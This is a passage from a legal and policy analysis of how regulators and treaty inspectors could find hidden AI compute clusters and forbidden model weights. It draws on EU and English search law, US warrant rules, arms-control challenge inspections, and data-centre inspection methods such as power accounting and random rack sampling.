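Courts also compare the scope of a decision with the evidence behind it. In 2009 the Commission ordered an inspection of Nexans, a French cable maker, that covered all electric cables. In 2012 the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, found reasonable grounds only for high-voltage underground and underwater cables, and annulled the rest of the decision. Covington's *General Court partially annuls dawn raid decisions* (2020) describes how the court applied the same test to decisions to inspect French retailers. The Court of Justice annulled those decisions completely in 2023 because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews behind its suspicions. A regulator relying on a delivery driver's account of a hidden cluster should therefore record the interview.

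The General Court used the reasonable-grounds test again in *Michelin v Commission* (2025), a case about suspected price coordination between tyre makers. It annulled part of the inspection decision because the Commission's evidence was too weak for one of the periods covered. Companies can win such cases, but only after the inspection has taken place, because challenging a decision does not suspend it.

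### Copied data and servers abroad

The Nexans inspectors copied data without first checking whether each document was relevant, then took the copies to Brussels to finish their search. Nexans argued that they had no right to do either. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in 2020, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment* (2020) records. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court held that an inspection must begin at the company's premises but can continue elsewhere, which reduces disruption to the company.

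The Commission's procedure for these copies is stricter than the judgment alone might suggest. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4) of Council Regulation* (2024) says that inspectors put the copies in a sealed envelope and invite the company to be present when they open it and continue the search. The company can review the files the inspectors select and object to any it considers irrelevant or legally privileged. The inspectors then wipe the storage devices they used for the search.

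The same note requires the company's staff to help. Inspectors can tell them to block user accounts, provide administrator access or disconnect computers from the network. Disconnecting computers would be especially useful in a search for model weights, because it could stop someone from copying the weights to another building. Inspectors would have to give the instruction within minutes of arriving and, if possible, at every site at once.

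Inspectors can also see data stored outside the building. The European Commission's *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018) describes an "access principle" under which inspectors can see any data the company can access, wherever the server is and whoever owns it. An engineer's laptop in Rotterdam could therefore give them access to weights on a rented server in another country. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, by contrast, the authorities would send an order to the company providing the server.

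The EU courts are now considering how far the access principle extends. In April 2024, the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has similar inspection rules. The inspectors asked for several employees' emails, and Nuctech replied that the emails were on its parent company's servers in China.

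In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the General Court refused Nuctech's request to suspend the inspection decision. He reasoned that if the Commission could not request data held outside the EU, companies would have an incentive to store their data there. He also noted that Nuctech had not shown that its European offices were unable to open the mailboxes. The vice-president of the Court of Justice also refused a suspension in March 2025, mainly because Nuctech had not proved that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm.

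Neither ruling decides whether the Commission's request was lawful. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026. At the hearing, Nuctech defended companies' freedom to structure their IT systems, as Crofts (2026) reports in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*. The court had not given judgment by mid-June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026).

In May, China's Ministry of Justice prohibited anyone from complying with the EU's measures (Xinhua, *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026). A company in Nuctech's position could now face EU fines for refusing and Chinese penalties for cooperating. If Nuctech wins the main case, an AI company might be able to keep weights away from EU inspectors by storing them on a foreign parent's servers.

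### What limits officials, and what happens when they break the rules

US law requires evidence about each place to be searched, but the British and European orders mostly rely on other limits. The premises must be under the named company's control, officials must stay within the stated subject matter, and the company can go to court afterwards. None of these limits prevents officials from entering ten of the company's buildings to find evidence that is in only one.

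English courts may admit evidence from an unlawful search. Under section 78 of PACE, a judge can exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair, but an unlawful search does not necessarily make it unfair. In *R v Khan* (1996), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed prosecutors to use a recording from a listening device that police had attached to a house without statutory authority. The owner of unlawfully seized property can apply to get it back, but a judge can let the police keep it if they would immediately qualify for a new warrant. An operator would therefore have little chance of recovering a forbidden model because of an error in the paperwork.

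EU law is stricter if the inspection decision itself was unlawful. The Commission cannot use evidence it obtained under a decision that a court has annulled. If the court annuls only part of the decision, the Commission can keep documents relevant to the rest. According to the Commission, the partial annulment in *Nexans* made no practical difference, because every document it had put on file was relevant to the part that remained in force.

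It is harder to challenge what inspectors do once they are inside. A company normally has to wait and challenge the Commission's final decision, or sue for damages if there isn't one. The Court of Justice applied this rule in *Alcogroup and Alcodis v European Commission* (2019), where two ethanol companies complained about how inspectors had handled legally privileged documents. This is a poor remedy for a company mainly worried that inspectors might leak its weights, because a judgment several years later cannot undo a leak.

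### Is it enough to name the company?

The best argument for these orders is that the suspect chose how many premises to use. If investigators have strong evidence that a company is hiding a cluster, it seems perverse for the company to gain protection by renting 40 rooms instead of one. Officials are also less likely to search an innocent person's premises if every room belongs to the suspect.

An order that names an organisation also lets officials enter several sites at the same time, before anyone can warn the others, and follow an invoice from one site to the next on the same day. Phoning a US judge for a warrant may be almost as fast. The larger difference is that English police do not have to convince a judge that the evidence is probably at the new site.

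The main objection to these orders is their breadth. A large company may have hundreds of offices and thousands of employees who have done nothing wrong, and evidence against the company gives very little reason to suspect most of them. Officials who can enter any of these offices may start with the ones where they hope to find something unrelated to the investigation. Like general warrants, these orders let officials choose which buildings to enter. An English police inspector or a Commission official is not well placed to judge a colleague's request neutrally.

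An order that names an organisation instead of an address seems reasonable for a company's own data centres and server rooms, if there is strong evidence against the company and officials cannot obtain a full list of sites. It would be better if a judge approved each unlisted address, even by phone and on weaker evidence than an ordinary warrant requires. The Fourth Amendment would almost certainly stop Congress from copying the British warrant.

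### The invented case

Suppose that the 40 buildings are in England and that deliberately hiding a cluster is an indictable offence. Leases show that the operator rents six rooms, each in a different building, and investigators have good reason to think it rents others through companies they have not yet identified. A magistrate could issue an all premises warrant that names the operator and lists the six rooms. If officers found an invoice for a seventh room that the operator controlled, a police inspector could approve a search there the same day.

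If the police had no reason to suspect one of the six rooms more than another, each would have at most a 17 percent chance of holding the cluster. For an all premises warrant, the magistrate would need reasonable grounds to believe that the evidence was somewhere on the operator's premises, but not that it was in a particular room. The police might be worse off if they knew that the operator had only those six rooms, because they could then list all its premises and would have to apply for an ordinary warrant. For that, the magistrate would probably want grounds to believe that there was evidence in each room.

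The warrant would not cover the other 34 buildings merely because they were on the regulator's list. Police would first have to connect the operator to a room in one of them. If a shell company had signed the lease, police would need evidence that the operator controlled the room, such as payments for the electricity or staff who held the keys.

The European Commission could not use Regulation 1/2003 to search for a hidden cluster, because hiding one is not a breach of competition law. The AI Act and Regulation 2019/1020 provide a power of entry but no duty to declare chips. A legislature could create that duty and combine it with powers like those in Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003. Inspectors could then enter all the operator's rooms at once and order staff to disconnect the servers. They could also search the operator's laptops for access to the forbidden model, which might lead them to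 copies they did not know about.

These orders are much less effective if the racks belong to a third party. An operator that rents computing time on a cloud company's servers does not occupy or control the server room, so an all premises warrant naming the operator would not cover that room. Under rules like Article 21, inspectors would need a reasonable suspicion about the cloud company's specific building. If there were 40 candidate buildings, each with a 2.5 percent chance of being the right one, they would be no better off than investigators in the United States. They might still be able to open the weights from the operator's office, but they could not count the chips from there.

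If the regulator does not know who the operator is, it has no company to name, and "whoever has the missing chips" would not be specific enough. A thematic warrant could describe the equipment by its use, but investigators would need to reach it over a network. The warrant would not help them find 750 chips that were not connected to the internet, or a copy of the model on a drive in an unknown person's desk.

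## Treaty inspections of undeclared sites

An English warrant or an EU inspection decision is useless in a country that will not enforce it. If a hidden cluster is abroad, inspectors need the consent of the government there, which it can give in advance by signing a treaty. No treaty yet gives anyone a right to look for AI chips, but three arms-control agreements cover undeclared sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand an inspection of a site in another. The Additional Protocol, in force in about 140 countries, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for undeclared nuclear activity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres, but it is not yet in force.

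### How a state requests a challenge inspection

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects those plants regularly. A state that wanted to cheat would probably use a plant it had not declared, so any member can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory.

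The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the detailed rules in an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A request for an inspection must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. It must also state which rule the country may have broken and include the information behind the suspicion. The requesting country can withhold the exact location at first, which helps preserve surprise, but must supply it in time for the inspected country to get at least 12 hours' notice.

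The requesting state must describe the location "as specifically as possible", with coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 metres of latitude) if it can. It should also draw a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. These details identify the site as precisely as a street address, but the requesting state doesn't have to say which rooms the inspectors should enter or what they will find there.

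A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council stops it. The Council has 12 hours to reject a request and needs a three-quarters majority to do so (Hersey and Ventura, 1998, *Challenging Challenge Inspections*). That is 31 of its 41 members.

The inspected state then has to meet a series of deadlines. For an undeclared site, they are:

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
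| At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The inspected state learns the location |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after they arrive | The state accepts the perimeter or proposes a larger one |
| 36 hours after they arrive | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 108 hours after they arrive | The inspectors get access inside the perimeter |

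With the minimum notice, up to five days can pass between the state learning the location and inspectors entering it. The state could also have 24 hours before it must start recording departures from the site, which might be long enough to load 24 racks of servers onto trucks.

The rules on departures would not work for model weights. Inspectors can check goods vehicles, but not people on foot or personal cars. Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, objected that someone could carry chemical weapons out in the boot of a car. Someone could do the same with a drive holding a model, or send the weights out over a network while the inspectors were still negotiating the perimeter. An AI treaty would need to require the state to cut the site's outside connections as soon as it received notice.

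### Nobody has ever requested one

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Hersey and Ventura cite a 1993 estimate that there would be 120 such inspections a year.

Members have instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Britain itself invited the OPCW after the Salisbury poisonings in 2018. Missions invited by the host government provide little evidence of whether a government would let inspectors into a site it was trying to hide.

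The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred cheating, but states have good reasons not to request one. A request is a public accusation, it may expose an intelligence source, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish. These reasons would also apply to AI, perhaps more strongly, because an operator can remove weights so quickly that inspectors might often find nothing.

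An unused procedure is also hard to keep ready. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. OPCW inspectors normally serve for at most seven years, so the organisation has to keep training new people for an inspection that may never happen. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

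### What the Justice Department told the Senate

A treaty can't authorise a search that the US Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from the Constitution's limits. The Senate therefore wanted to know how international inspectors could lawfully enter an American company's building before it voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

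In September 1996, the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that it expected most owners to consent to inspections. If an owner refused, the kind of warrant would depend on whether the company had declared the plant.

The OPCW would choose declared plants for routine inspections using neutral criteria, and their owners would know inspections were coming. The Department thought an administrative warrant, which can rest on a neutral plan, would be enough for these inspections and for challenge inspections of declared plants requested by another state.

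To inspect an undeclared site, the government might need a criminal warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone was violating the convention or the law implementing it. The Department admitted that the government would sometimes lack this evidence and that the inspection could not go ahead in those cases.

The Department argued that the United States would still be complying with the convention. The annex requires a state to give inspectors as much access as it can, but lets it respect its constitution's rules on searches and seizures. The same paragraph forbids a state from using this clause to conceal a violation. The next paragraph requires a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. A US official who couldn't get a warrant would therefore still have to offer something else, such as records or an interview.

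This reasoning implies that, under a similar AI treaty, the government could most easily get warrants for the data centres that operators had declared, which are the least likely to contain a hidden cluster.

### The law Congress passed

Congress implemented the convention in October 1998 with a stricter warrant requirement than the Justice Department had thought necessary. Section 6725 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the government to get a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection the owner does not consent to, whether or not the plant is declared.

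The government must show the judge why the OPCW selected the site, what evidence or reasons the requesting state gave, and any other evidence of a violation. The warrant must then specify:

- the type and purpose of the inspection;
- the type of facility, and which areas of it the inspectors may enter;
- the items, documents, data, equipment and computers they may inspect or seize;
- the samples they may take;
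- the earliest start and latest finish;
- the names of the inspectors and of the federal employees who will accompany them.

Congress could use most of this list for AI inspections with few changes, since the list already covers computers and data. Congress would probably need to add the logs and file hashes that inspectors could check.

Other sections protect companies from side effects of the inspections. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany nearly every team but bars employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies, presumably so that companies don't have to fear unrelated fines. It also forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States. A similar rule for AI might forbid inspectors from taking copies of logs abroad.

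Section 6727 allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. This seems to go further than the convention, which lets a state limit what inspectors see to protect national security but does not clearly let it refuse the whole inspection. A president who used the section could therefore put the United States in breach of the convention. If China adopted the same exception to an AI treaty, the United States could not be sure of inspecting any important site.

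### Do the critics' objections still apply?

The best-known legal criticisms of challenge inspections are about earlier drafts of the American law. Hersey and Ventura analysed a Senate bill from April 1997 that required a judge to issue a warrant if the government showed that the convention was in force, that it covered the site, and that officials had followed the right procedures. The government did not need evidence of a violation. Hersey and Ventura argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, because a foreign state's accusation is not probable cause.

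The enacted law fixes this problem by requiring probable cause. Rotunda's article had called for a warrant from a neutral magistrate, based on probable cause and describing the place and things in detail. Congress adopted almost exactly that for challenge inspections without consent.

Several of the other objections are also out of date. The 1997 bill would have stopped courts from issuing injunctions against inspections, but section 6725's rules on challenge inspections contain no such ban. Hersey and Ventura complained that a requesting state need not identify the relevant parts of a facility, but US officials must now identify those parts before a judge will sign the warrant. Rotunda wanted compensation for companies whose trade secrets inspectors stole, and another section of the 1998 Act allows owners to sue the United States if inspectors take their property.

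Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified against the convention before the Senate ratified it. He agreed with the law professor John Yoo that officials of an international organisation could not carry out searches under federal law. Yoo had suggested requiring a warrant from a federal judge, and Congress did require one where the owner refuses consent. But Pilon thought any such solution would ruin the inspections: "To the extent we render the Convention constitutional, it ceases to serve its purpose."

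The enacted law strengthens Pilon's objection. Hersey and Ventura point out that a state's suspicions will often come from spying, and that it won't want to reveal its sources. An American judge may then be unable to tell whether the information is reliable. If the judge refuses the warrant, other countries may assume that the United States is hiding something. Hersey and Ventura ask how Americans would react if Iran refused an inspection to protect a factory owner's rights.

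They probably understate how much evidence a judge would see. A requesting state must provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern, and US officials can add more evidence, though they may not try very hard to prove a rival's accusation against an American company. No challenge inspection has taken place anywhere, so no judge has had to decide whether a foreign request amounts to probable cause.

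Rotunda also argued that loopholes in an inspection scheme affect whether it is constitutional. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for office to take a drug test, partly because drug users could easily avoid detection by abstaining beforehand. Because *Chandler* concerned searches without suspicion, the argument has little force against a law that requires probable cause. It could matter for an AI treaty that relied on administrative warrants, because a company could argue that the inspections were unreasonable if anyone hiding a model had five days to copy it elsewhere.

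### How the IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear activity

The Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors make visits, called complementary access, beyond their routine inspections. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The IAEA decides where to go without needing a request from another state, although states often supply the information that leads to a visit.

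If the IAEA suspects a site the state has not declared, it can ask to take environmental samples there, such as dust wiped from a wall. A state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means.

In 2018, Israel's prime minister said publicly that a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. The IAEA took samples there in February 2019, apparently after someone had removed the contents, and still found particles of processed uranium. Inspectors who reached an emptied server room would have no equivalent test. Power cables, cooling equipment and marks on the floor might remain, but they would not show which chips had been there or whether anyone had stored a particular model.

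Governments can still refuse access, as North Korea did in 1993 when the IAEA used an older power to demand entry to two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. The IAEA had located the sites with the help of American satellite images. North Korea also announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA did not get into the sites, but its board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

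The Additional Protocol also provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or plants at many places to look for signs of nuclear activity across a region. This is the closest the protocol comes to a search for a site whose location is unknown. The IAEA's board must approve the method before inspectors can use it, and the board does not appear to have done so. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to check electricity records across a region.

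Congress implemented the protocol in a 2006 Act, which requires a less demanding warrant than Congress had chosen for chemical weapons. If an owner refuses complementary access, the government can apply for an administrative warrant by showing either that the IAEA selected the location under a neutral plan, or specific evidence that a declaration is wrong or incomplete and that the location holds evidence of this. The Act also bars wide-area sampling in the United States unless the president makes findings, including that the sampling will not expose anything of direct national security significance.

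One reason for the difference may be that the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspections there are not meant to find a secret weapons programme. The nuclear industry is also much more heavily licensed than the wide range of businesses that could hide chemical weapons. Today's AI data centres are more like those businesses.

### A search area of 1,000 square kilometres

The test-ban treaty allows by far the largest search area. A member that suspected a secret nuclear explosion could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, compared with New York City's land area of less than 800. The area would have to be continuous and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The treaty cannot take effect until several more countries, including the United States and China, ratify it, so inspectors have carried out these searches only in exercises.

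An area this large makes sense for a nuclear test. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but may not locate it exactly. Inspectors can narrow the area by flying over it, listening for aftershocks and measuring radioactivity. They may enter a building only if they show that they need to and that they can't do the work from outside.

The treaty also has a stricter approval process than the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to vote for an inspection, and they would have 96 hours to decide. Twenty-two members could therefore block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining, whereas blocking a challenge inspection for chemical weapons takes 31 votes.

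| Procedure | Search area | Who starts it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | One site, inside a perimeter | Any member state | 31 of 41 Council members |
| IAEA complementary access | A location that the IAEA specifies | The IAEA | Nobody votes, but the state may offer an alternative |
| IAEA wide-area sampling | Many sampling points across a region | The IAEA | The IAEA's board, which must first approve the method |
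| Test-ban inspection | Up to 1,000 square kilometres | Any member state | 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting for it |

A search area of 1,000 square kilometres would cover about three-quarters of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. An AI cluster produces no earthquake-like signal that inspectors could trace to the right building, so they would have to enter one data centre after another. In the United States, they would need consent or a warrant for each.

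### What AI proposals take from arms control

Most proposals for AI treaties start with the chips that states declare. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to check that the chips stay there. They think this could begin immediately if governments agreed to give access, whereas most of the more technical methods need years of research. If inspectors counted fewer chips than the manufacturers' records show were sold, that could be a reason to request an inspection of an undeclared site.

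Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large collections of chips spread over many places, as a separate goal. Three of their six verification methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency doesn't need the other state's permission to start looking. But Baker and colleagues note that third parties may have difficulty checking its reports, and an American judge considering a warrant would have the same difficulty.

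Scher and Thiergart are more confident than Baker and colleagues that whistleblowers and interviews would work. Iraq's history gives some support to Scher and Thiergart's view. UN inspectors had extraordinary access to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but Rotunda notes that they missed important information about its weapons until a senior official defected. Iraq then handed over more than 100 boxes of material. This is good evidence that insiders are valuable, and it suggests that relying on inspections without them is risky.

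*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides ten methods partly by how much cooperation they need. States could use satellites, whistleblowers and customs data without the suspected state's help, but could inspect its data centres only with its approval. They would naturally use the methods that need no cooperation to decide which sites to ask to inspect.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a full draft treaty in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would require owners to keep any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20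 kilowatts, so inspectors could be looking for something the size of a filing cabinet. A threshold this low would cover much smaller violations but greatly increase the number of rooms that might contain one.

An AI treaty would also have to settle who authorises inspections. A council vote makes little sense if the treaty is mainly between two rivals. New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, instead gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, though only at declared facilities. An AI treaty could give each side a fixed number of challenge inspections that the other side could not block. The limit would discourage harassment.

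Deciding how to treat a state's refusal is harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Either rule would count against the United States whenever an American judge denied a warrant. But if a treaty excused every refusal made on constitutional grounds, a government that controlled its courts could refuse whenever it liked.

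The best compromise is probably to let a state refuse access on constitutional grounds but require it to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question by a fixed deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires alternatives, but its annex sets no separate deadline for them. In the United States, Congress would also have to pass a law specifying which warrant the government needs. It could follow the 2006 nuclear law for data centres that operators have declared and the 1998 chemical weapons law for undeclared ones.

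### The invented case

Suppose the 40 buildings are in another country, and both countries have joined an AI treaty with challenge inspections like those for chemical weapons. The regulator's government would have to choose one building for each request. If it made 40 requests at once, the treaty's council might well reject them as abusive.

If intelligence reduced the list to the same five buildings as before, each would have about a 17 percent chance of holding the cluster. That is probably too low for an American criminal warrant, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not set a minimum probability for an inspection request. Requesting inspections of all five would give the government an 84 percent chance of including the right building. It would have to make the requests at the same time, because an operator who heard about the first inspection could start moving the chips.

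The United States would find it much harder to admit inspectors if the buildings were in Virginia and the requests came from abroad. If the operator and landlords refused consent, a law like section 6725 would require a criminal warrant for each building. US officials could instead offer to obtain electricity and tenancy records through a staged order like the one described earlier, and those records might provide enough evidence for a warrant for one of the five buildings. But the first stage of that order gave the electricity companies three days to respond, and the whole process would have to be completed within 108 hours.

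The forbidden copy of the model would probably be gone before inspectors entered. The 4-bit version takes seven minutes to copy, so the operator could make more than 1,000 copies in the five days between notice and entry. Cutting the site's network connections would stop the operator from sending them elsewhere, but under the chemical weapons rules an employee could still take one home by car.

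## Inspecting a shared data centre without exposing its secrets

Even with an order and an address, inspectors may have to work among dozens of tenants unconnected to the case. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of the web-hosting company DigitalOne took three racks from a data centre in Reston, Virginia. According to the company, dozens of its other customers were using servers in those racks, and several unrelated websites went offline. Inspectors looking for AI chips could do similar damage and might also expose trade secrets or the weights of a valuable model.

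### Who controls what

The landlord of a shared data centre usually controls the doors, cameras, power, cooling and the room where tenants' cables connect to outside networks. It may have keys to the tenants' cages (the locked metal enclosures around their racks), but normally not the passwords to their computers. A cloud provider owns servers, often in someone else's building, and its customers decide what to run on them. A single rack can therefore involve a landlord, a cloud provider and many customers.

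| Who | What they can usually show inspectors | What they usually can't open |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Floor plans, electricity meters, door and camera records | Tenants' cages and computers |
| Tenant with its own servers | Its chips, files and logs | Other tenants' cages |
| Cloud provider | Its servers, and how much each customer uses them | Files for which only the customer has the key |
| Cloud customer | Its files, and an explanation of its work | The provider's hardware |

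American courts generally treat a building with several separate occupants as several places, so a warrant for one tenant's cage does not cover the cage next door. In *Garrison*, the Supreme Court said that the police had to stop searching a neighbour's apartment as soon as they realised it was a separate home. Inspectors who discovered that half of a cage belonged to another company would also have to stop searching that half.

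In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police who had lawfully entered an apartment moved a record player to read its serial number because they suspected it was stolen. The Supreme Court held that moving it was a separate search, which required probable cause. So an inspector standing in a corridor can look through the mesh of a neighbouring cage, but probably can't open it and slide out a server.

A landlord or cloud provider can't keep inspectors out just because it is innocent. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent demonstration, although nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime. A warrant can therefore cover servers that a cloud provider owns and a suspect rents, if it identifies them. It should also specify what inspectors may do with shared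 equipment, such as a storage system that holds many customers' files.

### Freezing the evidence

Any notice gives an operator time to copy a model, and a day's notice may be enough to remove the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends that inspections often be at short notice and at random times. The landlord has to know once the inspectors arrive, because they need its keys and floor plans, but the tenant should not hear about the inspection until the inspectors have secured its cage.

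Some inspectors would guard the exits while others went with the landlord to unplug the tenant's network cables. Nobody should switch off the servers, because that would erase the chips' working memory, which may hold the weights in use and a key for decrypting the stored files.

Inspectors would then preserve the logs. Instead of taking them away, they can leave a sealed copy with the company and record each file's SHA-256 hash, which would reveal any later edit. The landlord's door, camera and electricity records are especially useful, because the tenant can't easily alter them.

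Disconnecting a tenant can be expensive if the same servers also run a lawful business, and an operator could program its servers to delete everything when they lose their connection. The order should therefore state who may disconnect the cage and for how long. If inspectors came only to count chips and found signs of a forbidden model, they would probably need a new warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court let police keep a man from entering his home alone for about two hours while they got a warrant. A court might well allow inspectors to keep a cage offline for a similar period.

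### Counting and identifying the chips

Baker describes two checks. In one, inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the operator's declaration and ask to see those chips, which can reveal that declared chips have left the building. In the other, they choose places in the building and compare the chips there with the declaration, which can reveal undeclared chips. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster mainly need the second check.

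An operator that can't produce a declared chip may claim to have recently shipped it elsewhere. Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that operators can't always use this excuse.

Someone may have to switch off a server and take it apart to read the serial number printed on a chip's module. Software can report serial numbers without interrupting any work, but the operator controls that software and could make it report false ones. A reply signed with the chip's private key is harder to fake, but not every chip supports this check.

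Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder still, and for now inspectors can be much more confident about how many chips are in a cage. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine activity logs and training records and look for signs of tampering. They warn that operators could hide hardware or doctor the logs, and they think that to detect unauthorised training, inspectors will probably need chips designed to keep suitable logs. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for the operations they perform and the power they use. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed ways to meter a chip whose owner wants to cheat.

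Both sides should sign the final count and note any disagreement. In the United States, federal officers carrying out an ordinary search warrant must leave a copy of it and a receipt for anything they take.

### Checking the power and looking for hidden rooms

An inspector can quickly check a tenant's declaration against the electricity meter for its cage. If the tenant declared 24 racks of ordinary servers using 8 kilowatts per rack, the cage should draw about 190 kilowatts. The same racks holding 94 H100 servers would draw up to 940 kilowatts, a difference far too large to blame on a faulty meter.

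Inspectors can do a similar calculation for the whole building. Suppose the electricity company supplies 14 MW, the racks in the known rooms use 10 MW, and cooling and other losses account for 3 MW. The missing 1 MW could be going to a hidden cluster. A 1 percent metering error in this building would be only 0.14 MW, but in a 100 MW data centre it would be 1 MW, enough to conceal all 750 chips.

Baker also borrows a method from nuclear inspections called design information verification, which means checking that a building matches its declared plans. Inspectors could measure the rooms to look for missing floor space. They could also follow the power cables and cooling pipes, because chips in a hidden room would still need electricity and cooling.

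For longer-term checks, Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors to known clusters. Power meters would help estimate how much computing the chips had done, and network taps would intercept the data passing between them. Trusted computers would then compare these measurements with the work the operator had declared. Some versions could work with existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved, and a tap that reads traffic between chips could itself leak secrets. Inspectors on a one-day visit will usually have to rely on ordinary meters.

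### How many racks to check

In a large data centre, inspectors may not have time to open every rack. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 racks contain undeclared chips and that inspectors choose *n* racks at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

chance of finding at least one undeclared rack = 1 − C(976, n) ÷ C(1,000, n)

The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain none of the 24 undeclared racks. For a sample of 116 racks it is 5 percent, so inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared rack. Baker uses a simpler formula, which allows the same item to be drawn twice and gives a sample size of 124.

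The size of the sample depends heavily on how the operator arranges its servers:

| Arrangement among 1,000 racks | Racks with undeclared chips | Racks to check for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| One server in each of 94 racks | 94 | 30 |
| The whole cluster in 24 racks | 24 | 116 |
| A tenth of the cluster | 3 | 631 |
| One rack, enough to run the forbidden model | 1 | 950 |

An operator's servers are easier to find when they are scattered around the building, if inspectors check every server in each rack they open. But if the operator puts only three racks in each building, random sampling is almost as much work as checking everything.

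The formula assumes that the racks stay where they are. If staff can move servers from unchecked racks to checked ones, inspectors might find nothing however many racks they open. Baker recommends watching the exits and examining anything that leaves a room before the room is inspected. Inspectors could also put numbered seals on the racks they have checked. Ansari argues that hardware for monitoring AI should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, and the same standard seems reasonable here. Inspectors could then recheck any rack with a broken seal.

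The operator must also be unable to predict which racks will be checked. If inspectors always checked every ninth rack, the operator could put its 24 racks in the positions they skip. Inspectors should draw the rack numbers after securing the building, and only a few at a time, because a full list would give staff hours to rearrange the rest. They also can't let tenants exclude racks as too sensitive without some other check, since the excluded racks could be the 24 they are looking for.

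Random sampling is intrusive, because an average sample of 116 would include about three undeclared racks and 113 others. It therefore suits an administrative inspection that covers the whole building under a neutral plan. A criminal warrant for one tenant's cage would not authorise random sampling across the building, and inspectors with such a warrant could open every rack in the cage. If the racks have individual meters, it makes sense to start with those using the most power and sample randomly to catch anything the meters miss.

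The cost of an inspection depends on how closely inspectors look. In a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, examining one chip in each of 116 racks would lose 11,600 chip-days of use, worth about $560,000 if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Opening the doors and counting the servers would cost far less, so inspectors should examine chips only in racks that look wrong.

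### Managed access

A tenant may have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. The layout of its servers could help a competitor, and its files may contain customers' medical or financial records. Some tenants do classified work. An inspector who could copy files might also steal the weights of a lawful model, which would be a worse security failure than many of the violations inspectors are looking for.

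Managed access is an arms control practice in which the two sides agree on limits to what inspectors may see and on other ways to answer the inspectors' question. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are running.

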